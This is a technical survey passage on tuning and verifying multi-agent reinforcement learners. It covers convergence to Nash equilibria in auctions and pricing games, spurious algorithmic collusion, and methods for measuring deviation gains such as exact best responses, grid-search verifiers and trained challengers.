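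In the version with capacity limits, demand is 70 units and each firm can supply only 50, so the lower bidder sells 50 units and the other sells 20. In a one-shot equilibrium, one firm bids 100 and the other bids 52 or less. In the version where the limits don't bind, demand is 50, so the lower bidder can supply everything, and the only equilibrium is for both firms to bid their cost of 20.

Each firm trained its own DDPG learner on its own profit, with most settings copied from DDPG's original robot tasks. A run lasted 15,000 rounds and counted as converged if the firms ended at an equilibrium. In the version with capacity limits, Graf and colleagues varied three things:

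- **Learning rates.** They tried 13 values each for the actor and the critic, from 0.00001 to 0.01. This gave 169 combinations, with ten runs of each.
- **Normalisation,** which rescales the numbers that pass through a network. Batch normalisation rescales each input across many records, and layer normalisation rescales the inputs within one record. They ran each type, and no normalisation, 100 times.
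- **Memory.** The networks saw either nothing or the two bids from the previous round.

| Normalisation | Runs that converged without memory | Runs that converged with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | about 100% | 98–99% |
| None | 99% | 93% |
| Batch | 77% | 92% |

Learning rates mattered even more. Runs converged most often when the critic learned faster than the actor, and far fewer converged when the actor's rate rose from 0.001 to 0.0025. Memory narrowed the range of rates that worked, although the best combinations still converged in more than 90% of runs, while the worst never converged.

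In the failed runs, both firms typically bid close to 100. Each then earns 2,800 per round, but either could earn 4,000 by bidding slightly less. The result looks like a price cartel, although a bad learning rate produced it.

The convergence test is lenient about the lower bid, accepting about three quarters of the allowed range of −100 to 100. When the actor learned very fast and the critic very slowly, some runs counted as converged because the low bidder had reached the bottom of its range, and Graf and colleagues doubt that the firms in these runs had learned anything. Ten runs per combination is also a small sample. If the true success rate were 80% everywhere, about 18 of the 169 combinations would still succeed in all ten runs by chance.

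Without capacity limits, the size of the replay buffer and the speed at which exploration noise faded mattered most. With a buffer of 50,000 rounds, the fastest of ten runs needed more than 100,000 rounds to reach the equilibrium. With 5,000 it needed about 50,000, and with 500 about 20,000. A large buffer keeps old records of profitable high bids, so prices fall slowly. With buffers of 256 rounds or fewer, bids fell quickly but did not always stay at cost, probably because the buffer soon lost the records showing that other bids earn less.

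The noise shrank by a constant factor each round, and a factor of 0.999 worked best. At 0.9, the noise is almost gone after 50 rounds, before the firms have explored much. At 0.99999, 86% of it remains after 15,000 rounds. Graf and colleagues show only the fastest runs for the different buffer sizes, so it is unclear how reliably the good sizes work. Even so, a buffer of 50,000 was adequate with capacity limits but far too large without them, so settings may not carry over between versions of the same auction.

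Some settings also changed how the firms competed. Graf and colleagues counted how often the firms swapped places as the lower bidder during training. Learners without normalisation swapped most often, while layer normalisation made them settle early. The distribution of final low bids differed between settings, even where similar shares of runs converged. Graf and colleagues concede that normalisation and memory are therefore modelling choices, although neither looks like an assumption about how firms behave.

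### Seeds and implementations

The seed alone can change a result. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2018 experiment by Henderson and colleagues in which runs with identical settings but different seeds gave learning curves that did not overlap. It also reports that with five runs per task on an Atari benchmark, a change with no real benefit appears to improve an algorithm in about half of all comparisons.

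Different implementations of the same algorithm can also give different results. In *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) ran five implementations of PPO on 56 Atari games. Three played better than humans in half of their trials and the other two in fewer than 15%, mainly because of small differences in the code. In a pilot study on deep Q-learning, for example, one library reduced exploration from the first step and another waited until much later. When they repeated an earlier study with a different implementation of DDPG, two of its three conclusions reversed.

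*Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) is the largest multi-agent study, with 82,620 experiments. It tests MADDPG and two multi-agent versions of PPO on tasks such as controlling robot hands and traffic lights. In 9 of the 18 tasks, the settings affected the results more than the choice of algorithm. Better settings alone improved performance by 53% on average. All the players in these tasks share one reward, so the study does not measure deviation gains. For competitive games, the best evidence is still the contrast between PPO's results in 2022 and 2025.

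### Why repeated play has many equilibria

In the fish war, countries that remember the past can sustain cooperation by threatening to punish cheating. The folk theorem is a general result of this kind for games that repeat unchanged. Roughly, if players are patient enough, any average payoffs the game can produce are the payoffs of some Nash equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it.

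Most research on pricing algorithms uses a market that Calvano and colleagues studied in 2020. Two firms with a unit cost of 1 set prices $p_1$ and $p_2$, and firm $i$ earns

$$(p_i - 1)\,\frac{e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25} + e^{(2-p_2)/0.25} + 1}$$

If the two firms meet once, both charge 1.473 in equilibrium and earn 0.223. If both charge the monopoly price of 1.925, each earns 0.337, but either could earn 0.412 by cutting its price to 1.66.

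Now suppose the firms meet every round, and each charges 1.925 if both did so in the last round and 1.473 otherwise. A firm that undercuts gains about 0.07 once and loses about 0.11 in every later round. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the later losses are worth about 2.2 today, so undercutting is unprofitable. The threat of returning to 1.473 deters undercutting whenever $\gamma$ is above 0.39, and at $\gamma = 0.95$ it can support any common price between 1.473 and 1.925. Both firms charging 1.925 regardless of past prices is not an equilibrium, because either could undercut every round and earn 22% more.

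The threat requires each firm to see last round's prices. Without that memory in the learner's input, only the one-shot equilibrium remains.

This matters for the auction of Graf and colleagues. Suppose each firm bids 100 if both did so in the last round and 20 otherwise. A firm that undercuts earns 4,000 once and then at most 1,600 per round, instead of 2,800 in every round. Undercutting is therefore a loss for any $\gamma$ above 0.5, and the learners used 0.99. With memory, a run that ends with both firms at 100 could be a failure or an equilibrium of the repeated game. The convergence shares include only one-shot equilibria, so such a run is counted as a failure either way.

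### What decides which equilibrium a learner reaches

Learners that keep exploring tend to reach equilibria that survive mistakes. Suppose two partners each choose A or B. Each earns 4 if both choose A. A player who chooses B always earns 3, and a player who chooses A alone earns nothing. A is the better choice only if the partner chooses it more than 75% of the time, so a few mistakes can move the pair from A to B, but moving back takes many more. Garrido-Merchán analyses a game with equilibria worth 4 and 3 and concludes that independent learners with constant exploration end up at the one worth 3. More samples, a larger network or a better learning rate do not help. A deliberate bias can help, such as making learners ignore some of the low rewards that a partner's mistakes cause.

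The choice of algorithm can also affect which equilibrium comes out. *Which Nash Equilibrium?* (2026) runs tabular methods on zero-sum games with many equilibria. CFR+ and R-NaD reached different equilibria, whatever the seed, and running CFR+ for longer moved its solution further from the most random equilibrium. In two-player zero-sum games, which equilibrium is reached doesn't affect exploitability because every equilibrium guarantees the same payoff, though some may win more against weak opponents.

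In other games, different results can all be acceptable. *Approximate Nash Equilibrium Learning for n-Player Markov Games in Dynamic Pricing* (Liu, 2022) studies a market in which the last round's average price affects demand. The deviation gain is close to zero across a region of prices, so two runs can stop at different prices in this region and both reach approximate equilibria.

### High prices: equilibrium or failure to learn?

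Calvano and colleagues trained pairs of tabular Q-learners that chose among 15 prices and saw both firms' last prices. Prices settled well above the one-shot Nash price of 1.473. When the researchers forced one firm to undercut for a single round, the other cut its price too, and both then returned to the high price. They concluded that the algorithms had learned to punish undercutting, as in the folk theorem.

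Deep learners have given conflicting results in the same market. Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2025), in *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained 20 pairs of each kind of learner. After 100,000 rounds, PPO's prices clustered tightly around 1.473 and deep Q-learning's were close to that, while tabular Q-learning's were higher even after a million rounds.

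Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, instead trained 100 pairs of agents with soft actor-critic, which combines a replay buffer with an entropy bonus. After 50,000 rounds, the firms' profits were on average about 30% of the way from the one-shot equilibrium to the monopoly level. Frick also reports that PPO went more than 80% of the way within about 5,000 rounds by charging high prices regardless of what the rival did. In the study by Deng and colleagues, PPO ended near the one-shot equilibrium. They limited it to 15 prices and measured its prices much later, but neither study isolates the cause of the difference.

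Researchers distinguish equilibria from failures to learn by freezing the policies and testing how they respond to deviations. Frick made one firm charge its best one-round price and then let both policies continue. This deviation was unprofitable in 36% of cases. Where it was profitable, the gain was usually only hundredths of a percent, partly because the measure spreads a one-round gain over 100 rounds. Against a rival that always charges 1.925, undercutting once would count as a gain of 0.22%, although undercutting every round would gain 22%. When Frick repeated the unprofitable deviations for five rounds, 83% remained unprofitable.

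A one-round test can also miss profitable deviations because, after undercutting, the firm returns to its own learned policy, which may react badly to prices it rarely saw in training. A better follow-up could make the same undercut profitable. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of tabular Q-learners in the same market, and a single undercut was not profitable in 92% of the pairs. They then calculated each firm's exact best response to its frozen rival, which is feasible because there are only 225 combinations of last prices. The best response raised profit by 17.5% on average, and only one pair was at an equilibrium. In five more pairs trained until their policies stopped changing, the best response still raised profit by 10.4% on average.

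Three other tests cast doubt on the idea that these learners had learned to punish undercutting:

- When a firm raised its price instead of cutting it, the rival still responded with a lower price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs.
- Facing an opponent that would cooperate until the first undercut and then punish forever, 77% of the learners undercut it within four rounds.
- When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched firms from different training runs, prices fell from 67% of the way between the one-shot and monopoly levels to 13%.

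The last test takes little compute because it needs no new training, but its results can be misleading. In the plug example, if one firm came from a pair that settled on A and the other from a pair that settled on B, they would earn nothing together, even though both pairs were at an equilibrium.

Profitable deviations can remain after training because the learners stop trying them. A Q-learner updates its estimate only for the price it has just charged, so once exploration fades, a low estimate for undercutting stays low even if it is wrong. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) lists low exploration, updating only the chosen action and frequent equal prices as known causes of "spurious" collusion, which also occurs in learners without memory. Those learners cannot punish undercutting, so their high prices are always a failure to learn. It is still unclear whether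 the same is true of deep learners with memory, because Frick's 36% comes from the weaker test.

### A tuning procedure

1. Choose a test game whose equilibria are all known and that resembles the real one. The fish war suits shared resources, matching pennies suits games that require randomising, and the auction suits price competition.
2. Decide what the players can observe before tuning anything else, because memory changes the set of equilibria. If the goal is the one-shot equilibrium, leave past actions out.
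3. Try many random combinations of settings. For DDPG, vary both learning rates, the buffer size, the noise decay and the normalisation. For PPO, vary the learning rate, the batch size and the entropy weight. Ten seeds per combination are enough to discard the bad ones.
4. Score each run by its largest deviation gain, calculated from the rules of the test game.
5. Rerun the best few combinations with new seeds, as Rudolph and colleagues did in the 2025 benchmark. If 25 runs all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 11%, and 100 successful runs bring this down to 3%. When comparing methods, start each one from the same initial weights for a given seed, as *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026) does with 25 seeds per method.
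6. Take several good combinations to the real game, not only the best one, and vary them again there. If they lead to different outcomes, estimate the deviation gains of each, since more than one may be an equilibrium.
7. Report every run, including the failures. Give the share of runs below the chosen $\varepsilon$, the largest deviation gain, how often each equilibrium occurred, all the settings tried and the version of the software.

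Averages over runs can hide what individual runs did. In the auction, if firm 1 bids 100 and firm 2 bids 40 in half the runs, and they swap bids in the other half, both bid 70 on average. Two bids of 70 are not an equilibrium, because either firm would gain by undercutting. The interquartile mean, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes as a way to compare algorithms, discards the best and worst quarters of the runs. If 20% of the runs fail, it leaves out every failure.

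## Checking for profitable deviations by calculation

A training run can end without reaching a Nash equilibrium even if the learning curve is flat, the policies beat other programs, and they no longer change.

In a symmetric zero-sum game, two copies of the same policy always average a return of zero, so the return curve is flat from the first step, whatever the players have learned. In other games, the curve can flatten even when a player would still gain by deviating, as it did in the failed runs of Graf and colleagues' price auction.

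Policies can also stop changing because the learner can barely move them. The largest shift that TRPO's limit allows shrinks with the policy's standard deviation, so an almost deterministic policy can seem settled whether or not it is at an equilibrium. Rawat (2024), in *Approximating Auction Equilibria with Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO on auctions and lists policy collapse at shrinking standard deviations as an unsolved problem.

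Win rates are misleading because, in games with hidden information, strategy A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A. A program that always plays rock wins every game against one that always plays scissors, yet has the maximum exploitability of 1. Rudolph and colleagues add that papers rarely test against the same opponents, so their win rates cannot be compared.

Learned strategies form an approximate Nash equilibrium only if no player can gain much by deviating alone. How reliably one can calculate each player's possible gain depends on how much one knows about the game.

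### Comparing with a known equilibrium

If a game's solution is known, one can compare the learned policies with it. Auctions are useful test games because their equilibria have very different shapes. Suppose bidders' values are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In equilibrium, two bidders in a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, each bid half their value $v$. If both pay their bids, win or lose, they each bid $v^2/2$. With three bidders and a winner who pays the third-highest bid, each bids $2v$. Rawat found that PPO learned near-optimal bids in auctions like these, but Rawat had not found settings that worked for all of them.

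Pieroth, Kohring and Bichler (2023), in *Equilibrium Computation in Multi-Stage Auctions and Contests*, did this for games with several stages. They trained REINFORCE and PPO on three kinds of game:

- **Sequential auctions.** A seller offers identical items one at a time. Each bidder wants one item, knows its own value for it, and leaves after winning.
- **Elimination contests.** Four contestants meet in two pairs. The higher bidder in each pair reaches the final, but everyone pays their bid. In the final, a contestant's chance of winning equals its share of the two bids.
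- **Leader-follower pricing.** One firm posts a price, and the other sees it before setting its own. The cheaper firm serves the whole market, and the follower gets the sale if the prices are equal.

The policy networks had two hidden layers of 64 units. Each setting had ten runs of 10,000 iterations, with 20,000 games in parallel on one graphics card. Players in the same position shared a network unless the experiment required separate ones.

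In the first-price auction with two stages and three bidders, whose values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the equilibrium is to bid a third of one's value in the first stage and half of it in the second. If the first winner had value $y$, each of the two bidders left in the second stage faces a rival whose value is uniformly distributed between 0 and $y$ and who bids half of it. A bid of $b$ therefore wins with probability $2b/y$. For a bidder with value $v$, the expected payoff is $(v-b)\,2b/y$, which is largest at $b = v/2$.

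In the first stage, suppose a bidder with value $v$ bids $z/3$, as if its value were $z$. If $z$ is above $v$, the bidder wins the first item with probability $z^2$. It wins the second item if one rival's value is above $z$ and the other's is below $v$, which has probability $2(1-z)v$. Its expected return is

$$z^2\left(v - \frac{z}{3}\right) + 2(1-z)v \cdot \frac{v}{2}$$

The slope with respect to $z$ is $-(z-v)^2$, so bidding more than $v/3$ lowers the return. Bidding less leaves the average return at 0.25 if the seller announces the first price. The bidder may then lose the first item to a rival with a value $y$ below its own, but it can work out $y$ from the price of $y/3$ and win the second item with a bid of $y/2$. The lower prices exactly offset the missed wins.

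A bidder who bids nothing in the first stage and adapts its second bid therefore has a deviation gain of zero against two equilibrium bidders. But the three policies are not an equilibrium. Each of the other two bidders now faces only one serious rival in the first stage and could gain by bidding less, so the check has to cover every player.

In the games with known solutions, Pieroth and colleagues measured a distance and a shortfall. The distance is the root mean square difference between learned and equilibrium actions, with more weight on signals that occur more often. The shortfall is how much less a player earns with the learned policy than with the equilibrium policy when all the other players play their equilibrium policies.

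| Game | Distance, REINFORCE | Distance, PPO | Shortfall, REINFORCE | Shortfall, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price auction, two stages | 0.0098 | 0.0054 | 0.0002 | 0.0000 |
| First-price auction, four stages | 0.0110 | 0.0056 | 0.0003 | 0.0000 |
| Second-price auction, two stages | 0.0075 | 0.0068 | 0.0001 | −0.0001 |
| Second-price auction, four stages | 0.0140 | 0.0072 | 0.0002 | 0.0000 |
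| Contest, first round, values public before the final | 0.0059 | 0.0029 | 0.0001 | 0.0000 |
| Pricing, leader | 0.0064 | 0.0053 | 0.0006 | 0.0001 |
| Pricing, follower | 0.0046 | 0.0059 | 0.0337 | 0.0435 |

The contest's shortfall covers both rounds. PPO was usually closer to the equilibrium than REINFORCE, and both were close.

Errors of the same size in an action can reduce the return by very different amounts. In the two-stage auction, a first bid that is 0.01 too high reduces the return by only 0.000009. The pricing follower does best by matching the leader's price exactly. With a cost of 0.3 and a leader's price of 0.8, it earns 4.6. Setting its price 0.005 lower reduces its earnings by 0.04, but setting it 0.005 higher reduces them to zero. The follower's shortfall is still only about 2% of its equilibrium return of 2.27.

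A policy can also have zero shortfall without being an equilibrium policy. In matching pennies, every policy earns the same on average against an opponent who plays heads and tails with equal probability, so a player who always chooses heads has no shortfall, even though another opponent could beat that player every time. Detecting this requires testing deviations against the learned opponents, not the equilibrium ones.

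Sometimes the known solution is the wrong benchmark for learned strategies. In the two-stage second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, bidders in the symmetric equilibrium bid half their value in the first stage and their full value in the second. When Pieroth and colleagues gave each of the three bidders its own network, both algorithms consistently reached a different outcome. In the first stage, two bidders bid more than in the symmetric equilibrium and the third bid less. All three bid their full value in the second stage. The third bidder won less often but paid less, so it earned slightly more on average, 0.2476 compared with 0.2466 for each of the others.

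Pieroth and colleagues had found no such equilibrium in the literature. A grid search over deviations, explained below, estimated that each bidder could gain between 0.0005 and 0.0009 by deviating, so the learned strategies at least closely approximate an equilibrium. A test based only on distance from the symmetric solution would have rejected these runs. In the first-price version, all three bidders ended close to the symmetric equilibrium.

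### Calculating exact best responses

Even without a known equilibrium, one can calculate deviation gains exactly if the game is finite and small enough. When every player observes the full state, fixing the other players' strategies leaves a single-player problem that dynamic programming can solve. This works even with a black-box simulator, provided it can start from any state. The pricing market of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso has 225 combinations of last prices and 15 possible new prices, so if the rival's strategy is fixed and nothing is random, 3,375 simulator calls give every reward and next state.

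Hidden information makes profitable deviations harder to calculate because a player must choose the same action in all situations that it cannot tell apart. Suppose player 2 in matching pennies moves after player 1 but does not see player 1's coin. A program that picks the best reply to each coin separately would calculate that player 2 can always win, even if player 1 chooses heads or tails with equal probability, when player 2's true gain from deviating is zero.

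Rudolph and colleagues handle this by calculating exploitability in three steps:

1. They turn each player's policy into a vector with one entry for each sequence of that player's actions and observations. The entry is the probability that the player's own choices follow the sequence. If $x$ and $y$ are the two vectors and $A$ is a matrix of payoffs weighted by chance, player 1's expected return is $x^\top A y$.
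2. They calculate $Ay$ and $-A^\top x$, which give the value of each sequence against the frozen opponent.
3. They work backwards through each player's information states and choose the best action in each one. This gives the returns of both best responses, and half their sum is the exploitability.

For example, suppose player 1 in rock-paper-scissors plays each move with probability 1/3, while player 2 plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Against player 2, rock earns −0.2, paper 0.2 and scissors 0. Player 1's best response therefore earns 0.2 and player 2's best response earns 0, so exploitability, the average of the two, is 0.1.

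The vectors are about 1,000 times smaller than the full game tree. Phantom tic-tac-toe has 19.9 billion states but only 6 million information states. The matrix $A$ is too large to store, so the program generates its entries as it needs them and splits the work by the 81 pairs of opening moves. On a 24-core processor, the calculation took 11 seconds for Liar's Dice, 27 seconds for each version of phantom tic-tac-toe and 47 seconds for each version of Dark Hex. The general routine in OpenSpiel, a widely used software library for games, ran out of memory on all five games.

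Calculating a win rate exactly can prove that a strategy is unbeatable. Rudolph and colleagues found a deterministic strategy for the first player in Dark Hex whose calculated win probability against a uniformly random opponent is exactly 1. A random opponent plays every possible sequence of moves with positive probability, so if any sequence beat the strategy, the win probability would be below 1. A measured win rate close to 1 does not prove that no opponent can win, as the Q-learning players in Littman's soccer test illustrate.

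The method needs the complete rules of the game, including the probability of every chance event. If a game with hidden information is available only as a black-box simulator, the method is therefore mainly useful on test games whose rules are known.

### Searching a grid of deviations

When actions are continuous, one can't test them all, but one can simulate each action on a grid against the frozen opponents and keep the best. *Verifying Approximate Equilibrium in Auctions* (Pieroth and Sandholm, 2024) works out how much of the gain from deviating such a search can miss in a single-round auction.

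A grid search can miss a profitable deviation because a bidder's return jumps when its bid passes a rival's. Suppose the grid has steps of 0.1, a rival always bids 0.301 and the bidder's value is 0.4. Bidding 0.3 loses and bidding 0.4 earns nothing, so the search finds no profit, although a bid just above 0.301 would earn almost 0.099.

The error stays small if the rivals' bids are spread out. Let $M$ be the number of sampled rival bids, with returns between −1 and 1. If at most $m$ of the jumps lie within distance $w$ of any given bid, two bids at most $w$ apart differ in average return by at most

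$$\frac{M-m}{M}\,L w + \frac{2m}{M}$$

where $L$ limits how steeply the return changes between jumps. With 10,000 rival bids spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, and $w = 0.005$, about 200 jumps lie that close, and the error is at most 0.045. If every rival bids the same amount, the bound is 2 and says nothing. Pieroth and Sandholm therefore require bids that change neither too fast nor too slowly with a bidder's value. This rules out, for example, bidders who all bid a constant amount because of a budget limit.

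The sampling adds an error of its own. With $N$ bidders and failure probability $q$, Pieroth and Sandholm bound it by

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2d}{M}\ln\frac{eM}{d}} + 2\sqrt{\frac{2}{M}\ln\frac{2N}{q}}$$

where $d$ measures how complicated the auction's payoffs are. For two bidders, $d = 2$ and 95% confidence, about 2.1 million samples give a margin of 0.025, before adding anything for the grid. A margin of 0.001 would take about 1.9 billion. Guaranteed bounds are therefore much wider than the estimates that people usually report.

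A bound on the average gain from deviating doesn't rule out much larger gains for some of a bidder's values. If a bidder could gain 0.05 by deviating at 1% of values and nothing at the rest, the average gain would be only 0.0005. Pieroth and Sandholm bound the gain for every value when bidders' values are independent, but only the average gain when one bidder's information helps predict the others'.

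Other methods use more of the game's structure to deal with the gaps between grid points:

- *Computing Bayes-Nash Equilibria in Combinatorial Auctions with Verification* (2018) uses the fact that for any fixed bid, the expected return is a straight-line function of the bidder's value. The best return over all bids is then convex, so between two grid values it lies below the line joining them. Pieroth and Sandholm object that its analysis leaves out the errors from sampling and from approximate best responses.
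- *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games* (2022) solves a discretised auction and proves that the solution is an approximate equilibrium of the continuous one, with an extra error that shrinks with the grid widths. It needs the probability distribution of the values, which a black-box simulator does not provide.
- *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Sequential Auctions with Verification* (2023) covers several rounds. For strategies from its own algorithm, the deviation gain splits into a finite sum of immediate losses, which the method can bound at finitely many points.

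### A verifier for games with several stages

Pieroth and colleagues built a grid search for multi-stage games. It needs only simulation and tests one player at a time against the others' fixed policies.

1. The program divides the range of each signal, such as a bidder's value or the last price, into 64 cells and the range of each action into 64 points. A candidate deviation is a step function, which assigns one grid action to each cell.
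2. It draws a random starting situation. At each stage the frozen opponents act as they learned to, while the program tries all 64 actions of the tested player and continues each as a separate game. A two-stage auction gives up to 4,096 games from each start.
3. For every signal cell in the last stage, it averages the return of each action and keeps the best action. It then repeats this for the stage before, assuming the best actions later on.
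4. It subtracts the learned policy's own average return from the return of this best step function. The difference is the estimated deviation gain.

Even with one stage there are $64^{64}$ (about $4 \times 10^{115}$) step functions, but choosing the best action separately in each cell avoids listing them.

The default number of starting situations is $2^{21}$ according to the main text, but $2^{23}$ according to the appendix. With $2^{21}$, checking a two-stage game requires up to 8.6 billion simulated games, which take about two minutes on one graphics card. Checking a four-stage game at the same resolution would require 35 trillion. Pieroth and colleagues therefore used only 16 grid points per dimension for the four-stage game, and the check still took about five hours.

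The verifier was tested on the two-stage first-price auction with all bidders playing the equilibrium, so the true gain from deviating was zero. With few starts, the estimate was much too high, because the program picks the action with the best simulated average in each cell, and when a cell holds only a handful of games, that action may be best only by chance. If a bidder knows its value and the first price, the second stage has 4,096 cells for each first bid, so $2^{21}$ starts leave at most about 512 games per cell on average.

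With enough starts, the estimate became slightly negative and moved towards zero as the grid became finer. Since a true deviation gain is never negative, a negative estimate means that the learned policy earns more than the best step function on the grid. An estimate slightly below zero is reassuring, but one far below zero shows that the grid is too coarse for the game.

The table gives the estimated deviation gains, averaged over ten runs. Ranges cover several players or variants of the same game. In the "shared uncertain value" games, an item or prize is worth the same to everyone, but each player sees only a noisy estimate of its value. With "affiliated" values, the players' estimates also share a common component, and the value is the average of all the estimates.

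| Game | REINFORCE | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| First-price auction, two stages | 0.0013 | 0.0003 |
| Second-price auction, two stages | 0.0033 | 0.0020 |
| First-price auction, affiliated values, risk-averse bidders | 0.0003 | −0.0001 |
| Second-price auction, shared uncertain value, risk-averse bidders | 0.0015 to 0.0016 | 0.0017 to 0.0019 |
| Contest with two weak and two strong players | 0.0026 to 0.0064 | 0.0040 to 0.0081 |
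| Contest, affiliated values, finalists see the rival's estimate | 0.0330 | 0.0167 |
| Contest, affiliated values, finalists see the rival's bid | 0.0039 | 0.0074 |
| Pricing, affiliated costs, leader | 0.0056 | 0.0189 |
| Pricing, affiliated costs, follower | −0.0740 | −0.0395 |

In the two-stage first-price auction, the gains are about 0.5% and 0.1% of the equilibrium return of 0.25. Pieroth and colleagues also describe the gains in the contest with affiliated values and public estimates as small, but 0.033 is many times larger than most of the others. If the estimates' components lie between 0 and 1, as in Rawat's version of this model, the prize is worth 1 on average. Four players in the same position could then earn at most 0.25 each, even if none spent anything, so a gain of 0.033 would be at least 13% of a player's return. REINFORCE's policies approximate an equilibrium much more roughly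 in this contest than in the auctions.

The follower's estimates are negative because the grid is too coarse, even with the 128 points used for pricing games instead of 64. The follower wants to match the leader's price, but a step function sets a single price for each cell of leader prices. To win every sale in a cell, the follower can charge no more than the lowest leader price in it. If a cell is 0.02 wide, this costs 0.01 per unit on average, or 0.09 on nine units. An estimate of −0.074 means that the response found by the search earns at least 0.074 less than a best response, so the search cannot rule out profitable deviations of a few hundredths.

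The affiliated pricing game also has several approximate equilibria. Different seeds led to leader prices in different ranges, typically between 2.2 and 3.7, and the estimated gains from deviating were similarly small.

### What the guarantee covers

Pieroth and colleagues prove that, as the number of simulations and then the number of grid points go to infinity, the estimate is at least as large as the true gain from any deterministic deviation that is Lipschitz continuous. A deviation is Lipschitz continuous if the action changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the signal. The opponents' policies must be Lipschitz too, as neural networks usually are. Signals and chance events must depend on the players' actions in the same way, and the payoffs must be continuous.

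Auctions violate the last of these conditions, because a slightly higher bid can win the item. The evidence that the verifier works for auctions comes from tests like the one with a true gain of zero. The theorem also does not bound the error for a particular grid, such as one with 64 points.

A small example shows why the opponents' policies have to be continuous. A leader chooses a number, and the follower answers 1 if the number is exactly $\sqrt{2}$ and −1 otherwise. The leader's return is that answer. Since $\sqrt{2}$ is irrational, it is never on a grid whose spacing is a fraction such as 1/64. The search therefore gives −1 as the leader's best return at every resolution, although the true best return is 1. If the leader currently plays 1, its estimated deviation gain is 0, but its true gain is 2.

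If the opponents' policies are continuous, a fine enough grid will find a profitable deviation, but a given grid can still miss it. Suppose the follower's answer instead falls in a straight line from 1 at $\sqrt{2}$ to −1 on either side, with slopes of ±300. This function is Lipschitz continuous, but its peak is only 0.013 wide. Grids with 32 and 64 points per unit both miss the peak and give an estimated gain of 0. With 128 points per unit, one point lies 0.00015 from $\sqrt{2}$ and the estimate rises to 1.95. Agreement between two grid sizes is therefore good evidence that the estimate is accurate only if the opponents' policies do not change sharply between neighbouring points. One can check this by evaluating the frozen policies on a much finer set of signals, which takes far less computation than rerunning the search.

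Pieroth and colleagues note that checking an equilibrium takes only polynomial time in a finite game where nobody has private information. They cite a 2014 result by Cai and Papadimitriou that checking is NP-hard when players have private information, even if the answer may be wrong by a constant amount. No method can therefore check every such game in polynomial time unless P equals NP. This concerns the hardest cases and does not rule out accurate checks in games with few stages and only one or two numbers to choose at each.

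## Checking by training an opponent against the result

Go, Stratego and most video games are too large for computing exact best responses, and a grid search is practical only for games with a few stages. The usual test for such large games is to freeze the trained policies and train a new learner to beat them. Any single-player reinforcement learning method, such as PPO, can train the new learner. The test requires only the simulator and the ability to run the frozen policies.

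### The procedure

1. Freeze the whole result, including the policies' randomness, their memory and any search they run before a move. If the result is a mixture, draw one policy from it at the start of each game.
2. Replace one player with a fresh learner, the challenger, and train it on that player's own reward.
3. Take the challenger's best checkpoint and play new games with it, then play as many with the original policy in its place. The difference in average return is the estimated gain.
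4. Do this for every player, then repeat with other seeds, other algorithms and larger training budgets. Report the largest gain and how much training it took to find it.

Step 3 uses new games so that a lucky challenger isn't mistaken for a better one. If 20 challengers are exactly as good as the policy they replace and each plays 100 games, the one with the most wins will have about 59.

With $n$ games for each policy and standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, the estimated gain $\hat g$ has a standard error of $\sqrt{(s_1^2+s_2^2)/n}$. With about 95% confidence, the challenger's true gain is above $\hat g$ minus 1.64 standard errors, and so is the player's deviation gain. The upper end of a confidence interval is not an upper bound on the deviation gain, because it limits only what this one challenger can earn.

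In a two-player zero-sum game, exploitability is at least half the sum of the two challengers' returns. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and the challengers play half their games from each side and win a fraction $p$ of them overall, exploitability is at least $2p-1$. This lower bound is 0.94 for a win rate of 97% and 0 for a win rate of 50%.

### Why a failed search proves little

A challenger cannot earn more than a best response, so the gain it finds is at most the deviation gain $d_k$ and can be much less. Suppose training in the fish war ends at the cooperative shares of 0.275, where either country could gain 1.08 by deviating. A challenger that learns to take 0.399 finds the whole gain, and one that stops at 0.34 finds 0.85. If a bad learning rate leaves it at 0.6, it earns 2.68 less than the policy it replaced, and the test finds no profitable deviation. This is why Pieroth and colleagues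 do not accept learned responses as verification of an equilibrium.

*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) measured how much of the available gain a good challenger fails to find. Its challenger, ABR (approximate best response), learns in the style of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi. Before each move, ABR simulates possible continuations, guided by a neural network that learns from the results. The simulated opponent follows the frozen policy. In card games, the search draws the opponent's hidden cards with the probabilities implied by the frozen policy and its past moves, because a challenger that saw the real cards could gain more than any legitimate deviation.

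In small games, and against very simple poker players, the true gain can be computed. The table gives the sum of both players' gains. A2C is a policy gradient method related to A3C.

| Game | Frozen player | Gain ABR found | True gain | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | Random | 1.47 | 1.56 | 94% |
| Liar's Dice | A2C | 1.53 | 1.58 | 97% |
| Leduc poker | Random | 4.07 | 4.74 | 86% |
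| Leduc poker | A2C | 4.46 | 4.78 | 93% |
| Texas Hold'em | Always folds | 1.50 | 1.50 | 100% |
| Texas Hold'em | Always calls | 1.61 | 2.33 | 69% |
| Texas Hold'em | Random | 8.71 | 8.80 | 99% |

ABR missed almost a third of the gain against a player who always calls, one of the simplest possible opponents. Local best response, an older poker method that looks only a little way ahead and values positions with a hand-written rule, found 99% of the gain against that player but only 65% against the random player. In all three Hold'em tests, the better of the two results was within about 1% of the true gain, which is a good reason to use more than one kind of challenger.

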